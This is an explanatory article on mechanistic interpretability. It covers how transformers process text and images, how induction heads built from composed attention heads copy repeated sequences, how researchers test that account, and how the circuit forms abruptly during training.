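# Induction heads and the tracing of information flow in transformers, from language to vision

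## How transformers process text and images

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of its input, and mixes information between them through attention, a kind of learned weighted average. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translating text. Nearly all large language models and many image classifiers now use it.

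Engineers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model has learned by studying its internals. One of the field's better-understood findings is the induction head, a component of language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. Understanding how such a component can exist, and how researchers could trace it, requires a fairly concrete picture of what happens inside a transformer between input and output.

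### One prompt, start to finish

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the sensible next word is "Mary".

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 words and word fragments. This prompt has 14 tokens, including the comma. The model replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. At first, the vector at the last position encodes only the word "to" and its place as the fourteenth token. By the end, the model must be able to predict "Mary" from the vector at that position.

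Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in between as a set of components that communicate through a residual stream. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Every layer contains attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) and one MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, and each of these computes something from the stream and adds its output back in. Writing xᵢ for the vector at position i, one layer does this:

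xᵢ ← xᵢ + (sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads at position i)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

The final vector is the embedding plus everything the components added to it. Information that one component adds stays there unless a later one adds its negative. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. This crowding is a large part of why looking at the vector directly is so uninformative, and why people trace contributions to it instead.

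The MLP is the simpler of the two kinds of component:

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

Here W_in maps the vector to a longer one, g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and W_out maps the result back to the size of the stream. The MLP applies the same weights at every position and processes each position separately, so at position 14 it takes no input from positions 1 to 13. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so much of the processing happens in them.

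After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector at position 14 into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. A gap of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. This gap, called the logit difference, is a standard metric in the field.

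Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the logits therefore split into one direct contribution from each head, one from each MLP and one from the original embedding, so an analyst can measure how much a single head added to the score for "Mary". Transformers normalise the stream before each component and again before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if the analyst treats the normalisation scale as a constant.

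### Attention: where to look and what to copy

Only attention moves information from one position to another. Without it, position 14 would have access only to "to" and its own position number, and no number of MLPs could produce "Mary" from that. The model could at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Tracing how "Mary" got from position 2 to position 14 therefore means finding the attention heads that moved it.

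A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value (64 numbers each in GPT-2 small). It takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, which gives a score for how strongly i should attend to j. Softmax turns position i's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head averages the values using those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues write it as:

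Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The number d_k is the length of a key. Dividing the scores by its square root keeps them from growing so large that softmax saturates and training stalls. A language model also applies a mask that sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity. Their weights become zero, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token from the input during training instead of learning to predict it.

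One more matrix, W_O, maps the averaged value back to the size of the stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever matter in two pairs:

score(i, j) = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d_k, where W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV, where W_OV = W_V W_O

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, and the sum runs over the positions j that i may attend to. The first pair is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. The two are separate functions that one can study separately. With a head's attention weights fixed at their recorded values, its output is a linear function of the residual stream.

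Some heads show this division well in the Mary sentence. On the QK side, Wang and colleagues found several late heads, which they call name mover heads, that attend from the final "to" back to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They tested the OV side without using attention. They took the vector at a name's position early in the model, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the three main name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the heads copy names in general, and their attention determines which name they copy.

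The separation also causes errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". "In" and "at" both attend to "keep", and the OV circuit, which has access only to "keep", raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They frequently found such errors in the weights of small one-layer models.

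In a model with more than one layer, heads in later layers read vectors that already contain the output of earlier heads. Later heads can therefore build on earlier ones, and induction heads depend on this.

### What changes for images

A transformer needs surprisingly few changes to process images instead of text. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) set out to apply a standard transformer to images with as few modifications as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 patches gives 196. Each patch is a list of pixel values (16 × 16 × 3 colour channels = 768 numbers), which a learned linear map turns into an embedding. The rest of the model uses the same residual stream, attention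 formula and kind of MLP as a language transformer. The paper's smallest model, ViT-Base, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream, the same as GPT-2 small.

Vision transformers drop the causal mask, though, because there is no next token to hide. Every image patch can attend to every other patch from the first layer on. Anyone tracing information through a text model knows that it moved from earlier positions to later ones, but in a vision transformer it could have moved in any direction.

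The output also changes, from a score for each vocabulary entry at each position to one set of scores for the whole image, over a fixed list of labels such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and a small classifier predicts the label from the token's final state. The class token starts out identical for every image, so any information it ends up with about a particular image must have arrived through attention. Other vision transformers drop the class token and average the final vectors of all the image patches, as in the models that Murphy (2026) trained for *From independent patches to coordinated attention*. An image patch can then influence the label directly, without any attention head moving its information to another position. The choice between these designs therefore affects which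 routes a tracing method has to cover.

Position is also less clearly defined for images than for text. The model adds a learned vector for each place in the sequence, but at the start of training these vectors don't encode which image patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn the two-dimensional layout from data. Murphy also points out that image patches are continuous, whereas text tokens are discrete symbols. The word "John" can occur twice in a sentence as exactly the same token, but two patches of the same blue sky will almost never match pixel for pixel, and neither has one obvious successor. A rule like "find the last time this occurred and copy what came next" therefore does not directly apply to a photograph.

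### Circuits, edges and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. (The QK and OV circuits are circuits in a narrower sense, as the two halves of a single head.) The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary sentences contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. At its core are three groups of heads. The first detects that "John" has occurred twice. The second passes this information to the final position in a form that steers attention away from "John". The third group, the name mover heads, then attends to the remaining name and copies it.

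An edge is a connection along which one component's output enters another component's input. In the same circuit, an edge runs from each head in that second group to the queries of the name mover heads and carries the signal to avoid "John". Because all components read from and write to one shared sum, each has a potential edge to every component in a later layer. A name mover head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 108 heads, nine MLPs and the embedding upstream of it, and each of these can feed its queries, keys or values, which makes 354 possible edges into one head. Most presumably carry nothing that matters for the task, so researchers have to find the ones that do. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that the edges found depend partly on the method. They use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial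 fraction of the full model's performance.

The basic test of a component is ablation, which means removing or replacing its output and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation of a name mover head sets the head's output to zero. This is crude because later components may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that the head is writing some name, but not which one. Resampling substitutes the output from a different input, and activation patching develops that idea into a tracing method.

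Ablation results need careful interpretation. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying, so the drop in performance understated what the name movers do in the intact model. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first was removed, but not when all of them were removed together. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, changing the value that replaces an ablated component's output can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

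### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. Induction heads became well known as a proposed explanation for this ability. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

Few-shot accuracy is the more intuitive measure. The prompt gives examples of a task, and the model has to continue the pattern. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the example "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which the model should complete with "Cairo". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the model ten such pairs and a query, and measure how often it answers correctly across 19 tasks.

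The token-loss difference involves no task at all. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Average the loss at the 50th token over many ordinary documents, do the same at the 500th, and subtract:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

A positive score means that the extra 450 tokens of context helped. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), who introduced this score in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, subtract in the opposite order and call the choice of 50 and 500 somewhat arbitrary. In their models with two or more layers, the difference settles at about 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the 500th token typically gets about one and a half times the probability of the 50th. Because the score measures only a difference, a model can improve at both positions without changing it.

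The two measures could disagree because long documents repeat themselves. Olsson and colleagues show this repetition with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "The Dursleys" is four tokens long and recurs several times, so a model that can only copy will do well on the later occurrences. Copying raises the token-loss difference but doesn't help a model predict "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues expected the two measures to go together on average, whereas Yin and Steinhardt, after ablating heads in 12 language models, concluded that they capture different things. A claim that some component "drives in-context learning" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

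## How two attention heads copy a repeated sequence

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in December 2021, in about the smallest models that could contain them. They trained transformers with zero, one and two layers and no MLPs, so attention heads were the only components between the embedding and the unembedding. The models typically had 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Apart from normalisation, the only nonlinear step was the softmax inside each head, so the team could multiply a head's weight matrices together and see its effect on every token in the vocabulary.

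In the two-layer model, some second-layer heads, when run on the opening of the Harry Potter novel, often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next. If "Dursley" takes three tokens ("D", "urs" and "ley"), such a head attends from a later "urs" to the "ley" that followed an earlier "urs", and copies it. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special START token at the beginning of the text and adds almost nothing. These heads are called induction heads, after the inductive reasoning that if B followed A earlier in a text, B will probably follow A again.

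### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the vector at each position contains only that position's token. A head's score for two positions therefore depends on the two tokens and, in most designs, on their positions. The key at B can't reflect that A came before it.

The next token should be B after START A B C A and C after START A C B A. The two sequences contain the same tokens, so a first-layer head that ignores position gives each token the same score from the final A and writes the same output in both. A head that attends by position could get both right, because the correct token is two places back each time, but it would fail if the gap between the two As changed.

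One-layer models have a cruder substitute. Elhage and colleagues describe these models as large collections of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, raise the probability of C". By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. These heads attended to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in ordinary text, and raised the probability of those tokens. This sometimes resembles induction. For example, the tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the full name and promote "alph". But this works only for pairs already stored in the weights, whereas an induction head works for almost any A and B.

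Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a formal version of this intuition. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision does this correctly for every input of length n, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits that grows with log n.

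The proof splits the input between two people. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob has an index and must output Alice's bit at that index after a single message from her. She has to send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message. In the model's input, Bob puts a question mark before the bit he needs, a zero before every other bit, and another question mark at the end, where the correct output is the bit he needs. In a one-layer model, the last question mark's attention to Alice's bits depends on Bob's tokens only through the softmax total. So for each head, Alice can send one averaged value vector and one total weight, and Bob can compute the rest. That takes about hmp bits, so hmp can't be much smaller than k. The argument fails for a two-layer model because the second layer's keys at Alice's bits can contain information about Bob's tokens.

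The theorem concerns growth with sequence length and doesn't settle what a particular model can do. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an hmp of about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens of context in Elhage and colleagues' models. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that such bounds allow fewer heads to be offset by higher dimension or precision, so they don't prove that a given number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. In practice, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

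### Three ways for heads to combine

The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* argues that if heads in different layers never used each other's output, a second layer would just add more heads of the same kind. A later head can use an earlier head's output to compute its queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition), or its values (V-composition).

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts as a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two original patterns. For instance, two previous-token heads composed this way would move a token's information two positions forward.

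To find out which heads combine, Elhage and colleagues computed a score from the weights alone. Write E for the earlier head's W_OV, S for the later head's W_QK and M for the later head's W_OV. In the notation used so far, the scores are:

Q-composition: ‖E S‖ / (‖E‖ ‖S‖)

K-composition: ‖E Sᵀ‖ / (‖E‖ ‖S‖)

V-composition: ‖E M‖ / (‖E‖ ‖M‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head does not read. Random matrices overlap a little by chance, so the team subtracted the expected score for random matrices of the same shapes.

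Their original figure showed only one kind of substantial composition, K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads. The team later published a correction because their software had reordered the matrices to save time, which preserves eigenvalues but not Frobenius norms. The figure had actually measured how far an induction head builds its queries from the same subspace that the previous-token head writes to. This measure happens to be large for induction and filters out other kinds of composition. In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

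V-composition seems to matter little in this model. Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and removed the contribution of all virtual heads together, and the loss changed only slightly. The test doesn't measure the effect of Q- and K-composition, because they act through the attention patterns, which were frozen.

They write the simplest form of the mechanism as Id ⊗ A(previous) ⊗ W, one term in the expanded formula for an induction head's attention scores. The left-hand part, Id, is the identity: on the query side nothing moves, so the query comes straight from the current token. A(previous) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, and on the key side it shifts information forward by one place. Each position's key therefore describes the token before it. W is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it gives the score for each pairing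 of a current token with an earlier position's predecessor. For a head that used only this term, and a previous-token head that always attended exactly one place back, it would come to:

score(i, j) = W(tᵢ, tⱼ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the token at position i. If W has large entries wherever row and column are the same token, position i attends to every position j whose predecessor matches tᵢ. The token at j plays no part in this score. It matters only to the OV circuit, which copies it.

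### A worked example

We return to the sequence START A B C A, now with made-up numbers. The previous-token head runs first. At each position, it writes the preceding token into the residual stream, in directions separate from the current token's own embedding. START has no predecessor, so at that position the head can only attend to START itself.

In the second layer, the query at the final A encodes "A", and the induction head compares it with the token before each position. Suppose that, after division by √d_k, a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0.

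| Position | Token | Predecessor written beside it | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | START | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | START | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, the softmax attention to B is 148.4 / (148.4 + 4) = 0.974. Suppose also that the OV circuit has a copying gain of 4, so that full attention to a token would add 4 to that token's logit. The head then adds 4 × 0.974, or about 3.9, to the logit of B. This multiplies B's probability by about 49 relative to that of a token that doesn't occur in the sequence.

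The same weights give START A C B A the right answer too. C now has A beside it, so C gets the 5.

A score of 5 would be too low in a long text. With 2,048 positions and one match, B's share of the attention would fall to about 0.07, and restoring it to 0.974 would take a score of about 11.2. Repetition also creates ties. In START A B C A D A, B and D both follow an earlier A, so each gets about 0.49 of the attention and about 2 extra logits. D, the more recent successor, is the correct answer in the formal task, but this minimal head cannot rank it above B.

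The example also shows why attention patterns can mislead. The induction head's pattern shows the final A attending to B, but not that this attention depends on the A before B. Gradients can also miss this dependence, as Elhage and colleagues warn. At a weight of 0.974, a small change in B's score moves the weight only a tenth as much as it would at 0.5. A method that measures importance by gradients would therefore assign little importance to the A before B, although the whole prediction depends on it.

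### Testing the account

If this account is right, two matrices should match tokens with themselves: W, which compares tokens, and the full OV matrix, which maps an attended token to the head's effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues checked both using eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of the full OV matrix means that some weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is roughly what copying is. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. The eigenvalues can be summarized by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if they are all positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix.

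When the team plotted every head by these two measures, all the induction heads landed in the extreme corner where both are positive. The team had first noticed these heads because of their K-composition, but that didn't guarantee this result, because a composition score measures only the size of an overlap, and a large overlap could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying for every token, however. The matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet its first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the test as strong evidence of copying on average.

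In another test, the model received a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated three times, so statistics about which words usually follow which were no help. The induction heads still attended from each repeated token to the one after its earlier copy, as the account predicts. A head that relied on stored pairs probably could not do this.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much of a head's behaviour the two-head account covers, which neither check does. Their study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used another two-layer attention-only model. They selected tokens after which induction is often useful. On these the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs computed on an unrelated text. They then gave the heads information from the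 original text only along the routes in the two-head account, fed them the unrelated text along all other routes, and calculated how much of the 0.053 increase this removed.

Building the values only from token embeddings closed 90% of the gap. Building the keys only from the previous-token head closed 79%, and building the queries only from token embeddings closed 51%. Applying all three restrictions at once closed 35%. The team guessed that the heads were matching on more than one token and using other first-layer heads that mostly attend to copies of the current token. A revised account that allowed for this, with queries and keys drawing on the current token and the two before it, closed 86%.

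The simple circuit exists, but on this measure it is well short of a full description, even in a tiny model. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, written by someone who had worked at Redwood, leaves open whether the simple account is mostly true with details missing or only a small part of what goes on. When the Redwood team asked some of the researchers behind the 2022 paper on induction heads to guess the 35% figure, their guesses were roughly close, so it does not seem to have surprised specialists.

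### Defining induction heads by behaviour

The 2021 paper had no exact definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues needed one that worked for large models, since they wanted to test whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. They defined an induction head by two properties, both measured on repeated random tokens:

- Prefix matching: the head attends from the current token to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of it.
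- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To score prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention from each token to the positions just after its earlier copies. To score copying, they measured the share of the head's positive effect on the logits that went to the attended token. In their small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with the eigenvalue tests. Heads vary continuously on both scores, so any cutoff is arbitrary.

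Many later studies use a single induction score based on attention. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give it for a random sequence of N tokens followed by an exact repeat:

I = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. Position i in the second copy repeats the token at i − N, so i − N + 1 is the position just after the earlier occurrence. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. With N = 1,000, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.0007. The formula measures only prefix matching, so a head could score 1 without copying anything.

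Bajaj and colleagues applied the score to four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The base models' average scores ranged from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in Mistral-7B, and most heads within a model scored about the same. These surprisingly high averages suggest that the score does not separate induction heads from other heads very sharply in these models.

Even so, the ranking picked out heads that matter for copying. The team gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, this probability fell from 0.0042 with only the top-scoring head ablated to 0.0002 with the top 100 ablated. Ablating 100 random heads from outside the top 300 raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. The probabilities were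 low throughout (the highest for any instruction-tuned model was 0.043, in Mistral), perhaps because one repeated word in a random list is weak evidence that the list is starting again.

The behavioural definition does not specify how a head produces the behaviour or what else the head does. *Some common confusion about induction heads* reports that two of GPT-2 small's name mover heads from the Mary sentences rank in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying, so they are induction heads by this definition. In those sentences, though, they copy "Mary", which does not follow an earlier "to". The post suggests that such heads may fall back on induction when the tokens are random and there is nothing else to use.

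### Pointer arithmetic

Two heads can also produce induction through Q-composition, where the first head copies a token's position instead of its identity. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2.

In START A B C A, the earlier head attends from the final A, at position 5, to the previous A, at position 2. It copies the positional embedding of position 2 into the residual stream at position 5, where it serves as a pointer. The induction head shifts this pointer forward by one to form its query, so it attends to position 3, where B is. The copying then works as before.

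The shift is simple if the model encodes position with sines and cosines. Suppose the embedding of position p includes cos(ωp) and sin(ωp), for some frequency ω. Moving from p to p + 1 rotates this pair by the angle ω, whatever p is, so one fixed matrix can perform the shift at every position. A head's query weights can include that matrix.

The two mechanisms store the information needed to find B in different places. In K-composition, B's position already records that the previous token was A before the second A appears. In pointer arithmetic, B's key needs only B's own position, and the position of the first A is stored at the second A. Searching only for a previous-token head would therefore miss pointer arithmetic.

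The pointer version requires positions to be in the residual stream, because the earlier head has to copy a position through its OV circuit. GPT-2 adds positions to the stream, but Elhage and colleagues' models added position information only when computing queries and keys. Rotary embeddings, a popular method that rotates queries and keys according to position, also keep it out of the stream. *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the circuit, notes that transformers seem able to recover positions on their own, which might make the pointer version possible in these models too. Its author knew of no evidence that this happens.

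### What the weight analysis left out

The largest omission is the MLPs. With frozen attention patterns, an attention-only model splits into separate linear paths, each with its own matrix, but an MLP's nonlinear function prevents this split. Once an MLP has processed the vector at A, no fixed table W gives the score between two tokens, because the MLP's output depends on everything else earlier heads have written there. Elhage and colleagues called the omission a major weakness of their work. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues still could not reverse engineer induction heads from the weights of models with MLPs.

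Elhage and colleagues found many induction heads in large models, and report that K-composition with a previous-token head is the basic building block there too. In the small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer, where their output goes straight to the logits. But in Olsson and colleagues' models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half, so many later heads and MLPs could process their output. Direct copying may then be only part of their effect.

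The minimal circuit also matches on only one token, while real heads often use more. Elhage and colleagues saw other two-layer models develop a head that attends further back than the previous token, which would let an induction head match a longer stretch of text. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) reports that some heads use the tokens before the match to choose between several earlier occurrences, and attend to the successor that correctly predicts the next token. This would break the tie between B and D in START A B C A D A whenever the tokens before each A help show which comes next.

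Olsson and colleagues suspected that in larger models the same mechanism compares abstract features instead of exact tokens, so that a word could match its translation. They could not confirm this from the weights, so they relied on indirect evidence, much of it from the short period early in training when induction heads form.

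## How induction heads form during training

A transformer begins training with random weights, so it has to learn every part of the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues followed this process in 34 transformers by saving snapshots of each model as it trained. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early and suddenly.

### The phase change

Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared. The loss curve also has a bump there, where the loss briefly falls faster than just before or after. Elsewhere the curve only flattens. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. Afterwards the token-loss difference stayed level in models of many different sizes. One-layer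 models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from a longer context.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect if they had started copying. In the Harry Potter passage, they got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This mistake is hard to explain without some kind of copying, whereas many things could improve predictions on repeated text.

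More than 75% of the final token-loss difference formed in this window, but induction heads may not account for all of that share. Olsson and colleagues checked some alternative explanations. No scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay coincided with the window, and a few small models trained on another dataset went through the same change. All the other models, however, saw the same tokens in the same order.

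They also list confounds that they could not rule out:

- They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, and with so few, two separate changes can easily look simultaneous.
- Something else might have caused both the heads and the improvement. Perhaps this is when a model learns to combine layers at all, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.
- The flat 0.4 afterwards could hide later changes. The loss at token 50 keeps falling, and it is probably harder to stay a fixed amount ahead of a better baseline, so new mechanisms may be helping.

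Because of the last point, they consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

### Smeared keys

Two things rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer would be enough for induction. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

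k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Each head has one trainable number α, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a share between 0 and 1. This is the share of each position's key that comes from its own token, and the rest comes from the preceding token. The first key has no predecessor and stays unchanged. If the share is near 0, every other position's key is almost the same as the preceding token's key. In START A B C A, the key at B is then close to A's key, so a first-layer head can attend from the final A to B without a previous-token head.

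If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction, with one-layer models now showing the improvement and deeper models showing it sooner.

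The one-layer result also makes the second confound less plausible, since a one-layer model has no other layer to combine with. But smeared keys could help any mechanism that depends on the preceding token, not only induction. The modification also made less difference in larger models, so the experiment is weaker evidence about them. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, which allows for other mechanisms in large models.

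### Why formation is abrupt

Induction circuits appear suddenly, which is puzzling because training changes weights a little at a time. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by intervening while a model trained.

One study trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on a small classification task. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label, so for "A 0 B 1 A" the answer is 0. Labels were random in every sequence, which made memorising them useless. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the context, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time. Then induction heads formed and accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

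Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position's residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches queries to keys.
5. It copies the value it finds to the output.

They then used a method they call clamping, which holds some of these computations at their finished form from the first training step while the model learns the rest. They kept only one second-layer head active, which can learn the task by itself, though more slowly than eight heads together.

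| Computations clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 | A sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| 5 and the value part of 3 | All of the matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 5 and the value part of 3 | Matching in the second layer | Close to a smooth exponential |
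| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key parts of 3 | Copying | Smooth exponential |

This pattern suggests three subcircuits: the previous-token head (steps 1 and 2), the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Matching and copying each improve smoothly when everything else is in place. The sudden drop appears when the model has to learn several subcircuits together.

A toy model shows why this might happen. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but three single numbers are enough to see the point. Suppose training has to make the product of a, b and c equal to 1:

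L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If a, b and c all start at 0.1, each changes at a rate of only about 0.01, so the loss barely moves for a long time. As each number grows, the other two change faster, and the loss suddenly drops. Clamping b and c at 1 instead makes the rate for a equal to 1 − a. That rate starts at 0.9, ninety times as fast, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially with no plateau.

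In the transformer, better matching barely lowers the loss while the head still copies badly, and better copying barely lowers it while the head attends to the wrong label, so there is little pressure to improve either. The parts still improve during the plateau, but each slows the others' progress. The clamping results are causal evidence for this, at least in one small model, while the product of three numbers is only an analogy.

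People had already suspected the first two subcircuits, but the importance of copying was a surprise because earlier work had mostly treated it as easy. Copying also helps to explain the timing of the phase change. Adding characters to the training data slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the phase change. Singh and colleagues conjecture that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way.

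*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes something similar in shallow transformers on other algorithmic tasks, such as computing moving sums. During the plateau, these models learn a partial solution, like the 50% guess above. Learning where to attend is key to getting past the plateau.

### What has been proved

Clamping shows how the parts depend on each other, but not the order in which they form during ordinary training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that the parts form in a particular order in a very simplified transformer. It has two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to a shared stream. The input is a list of N item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model must produce that item's label.

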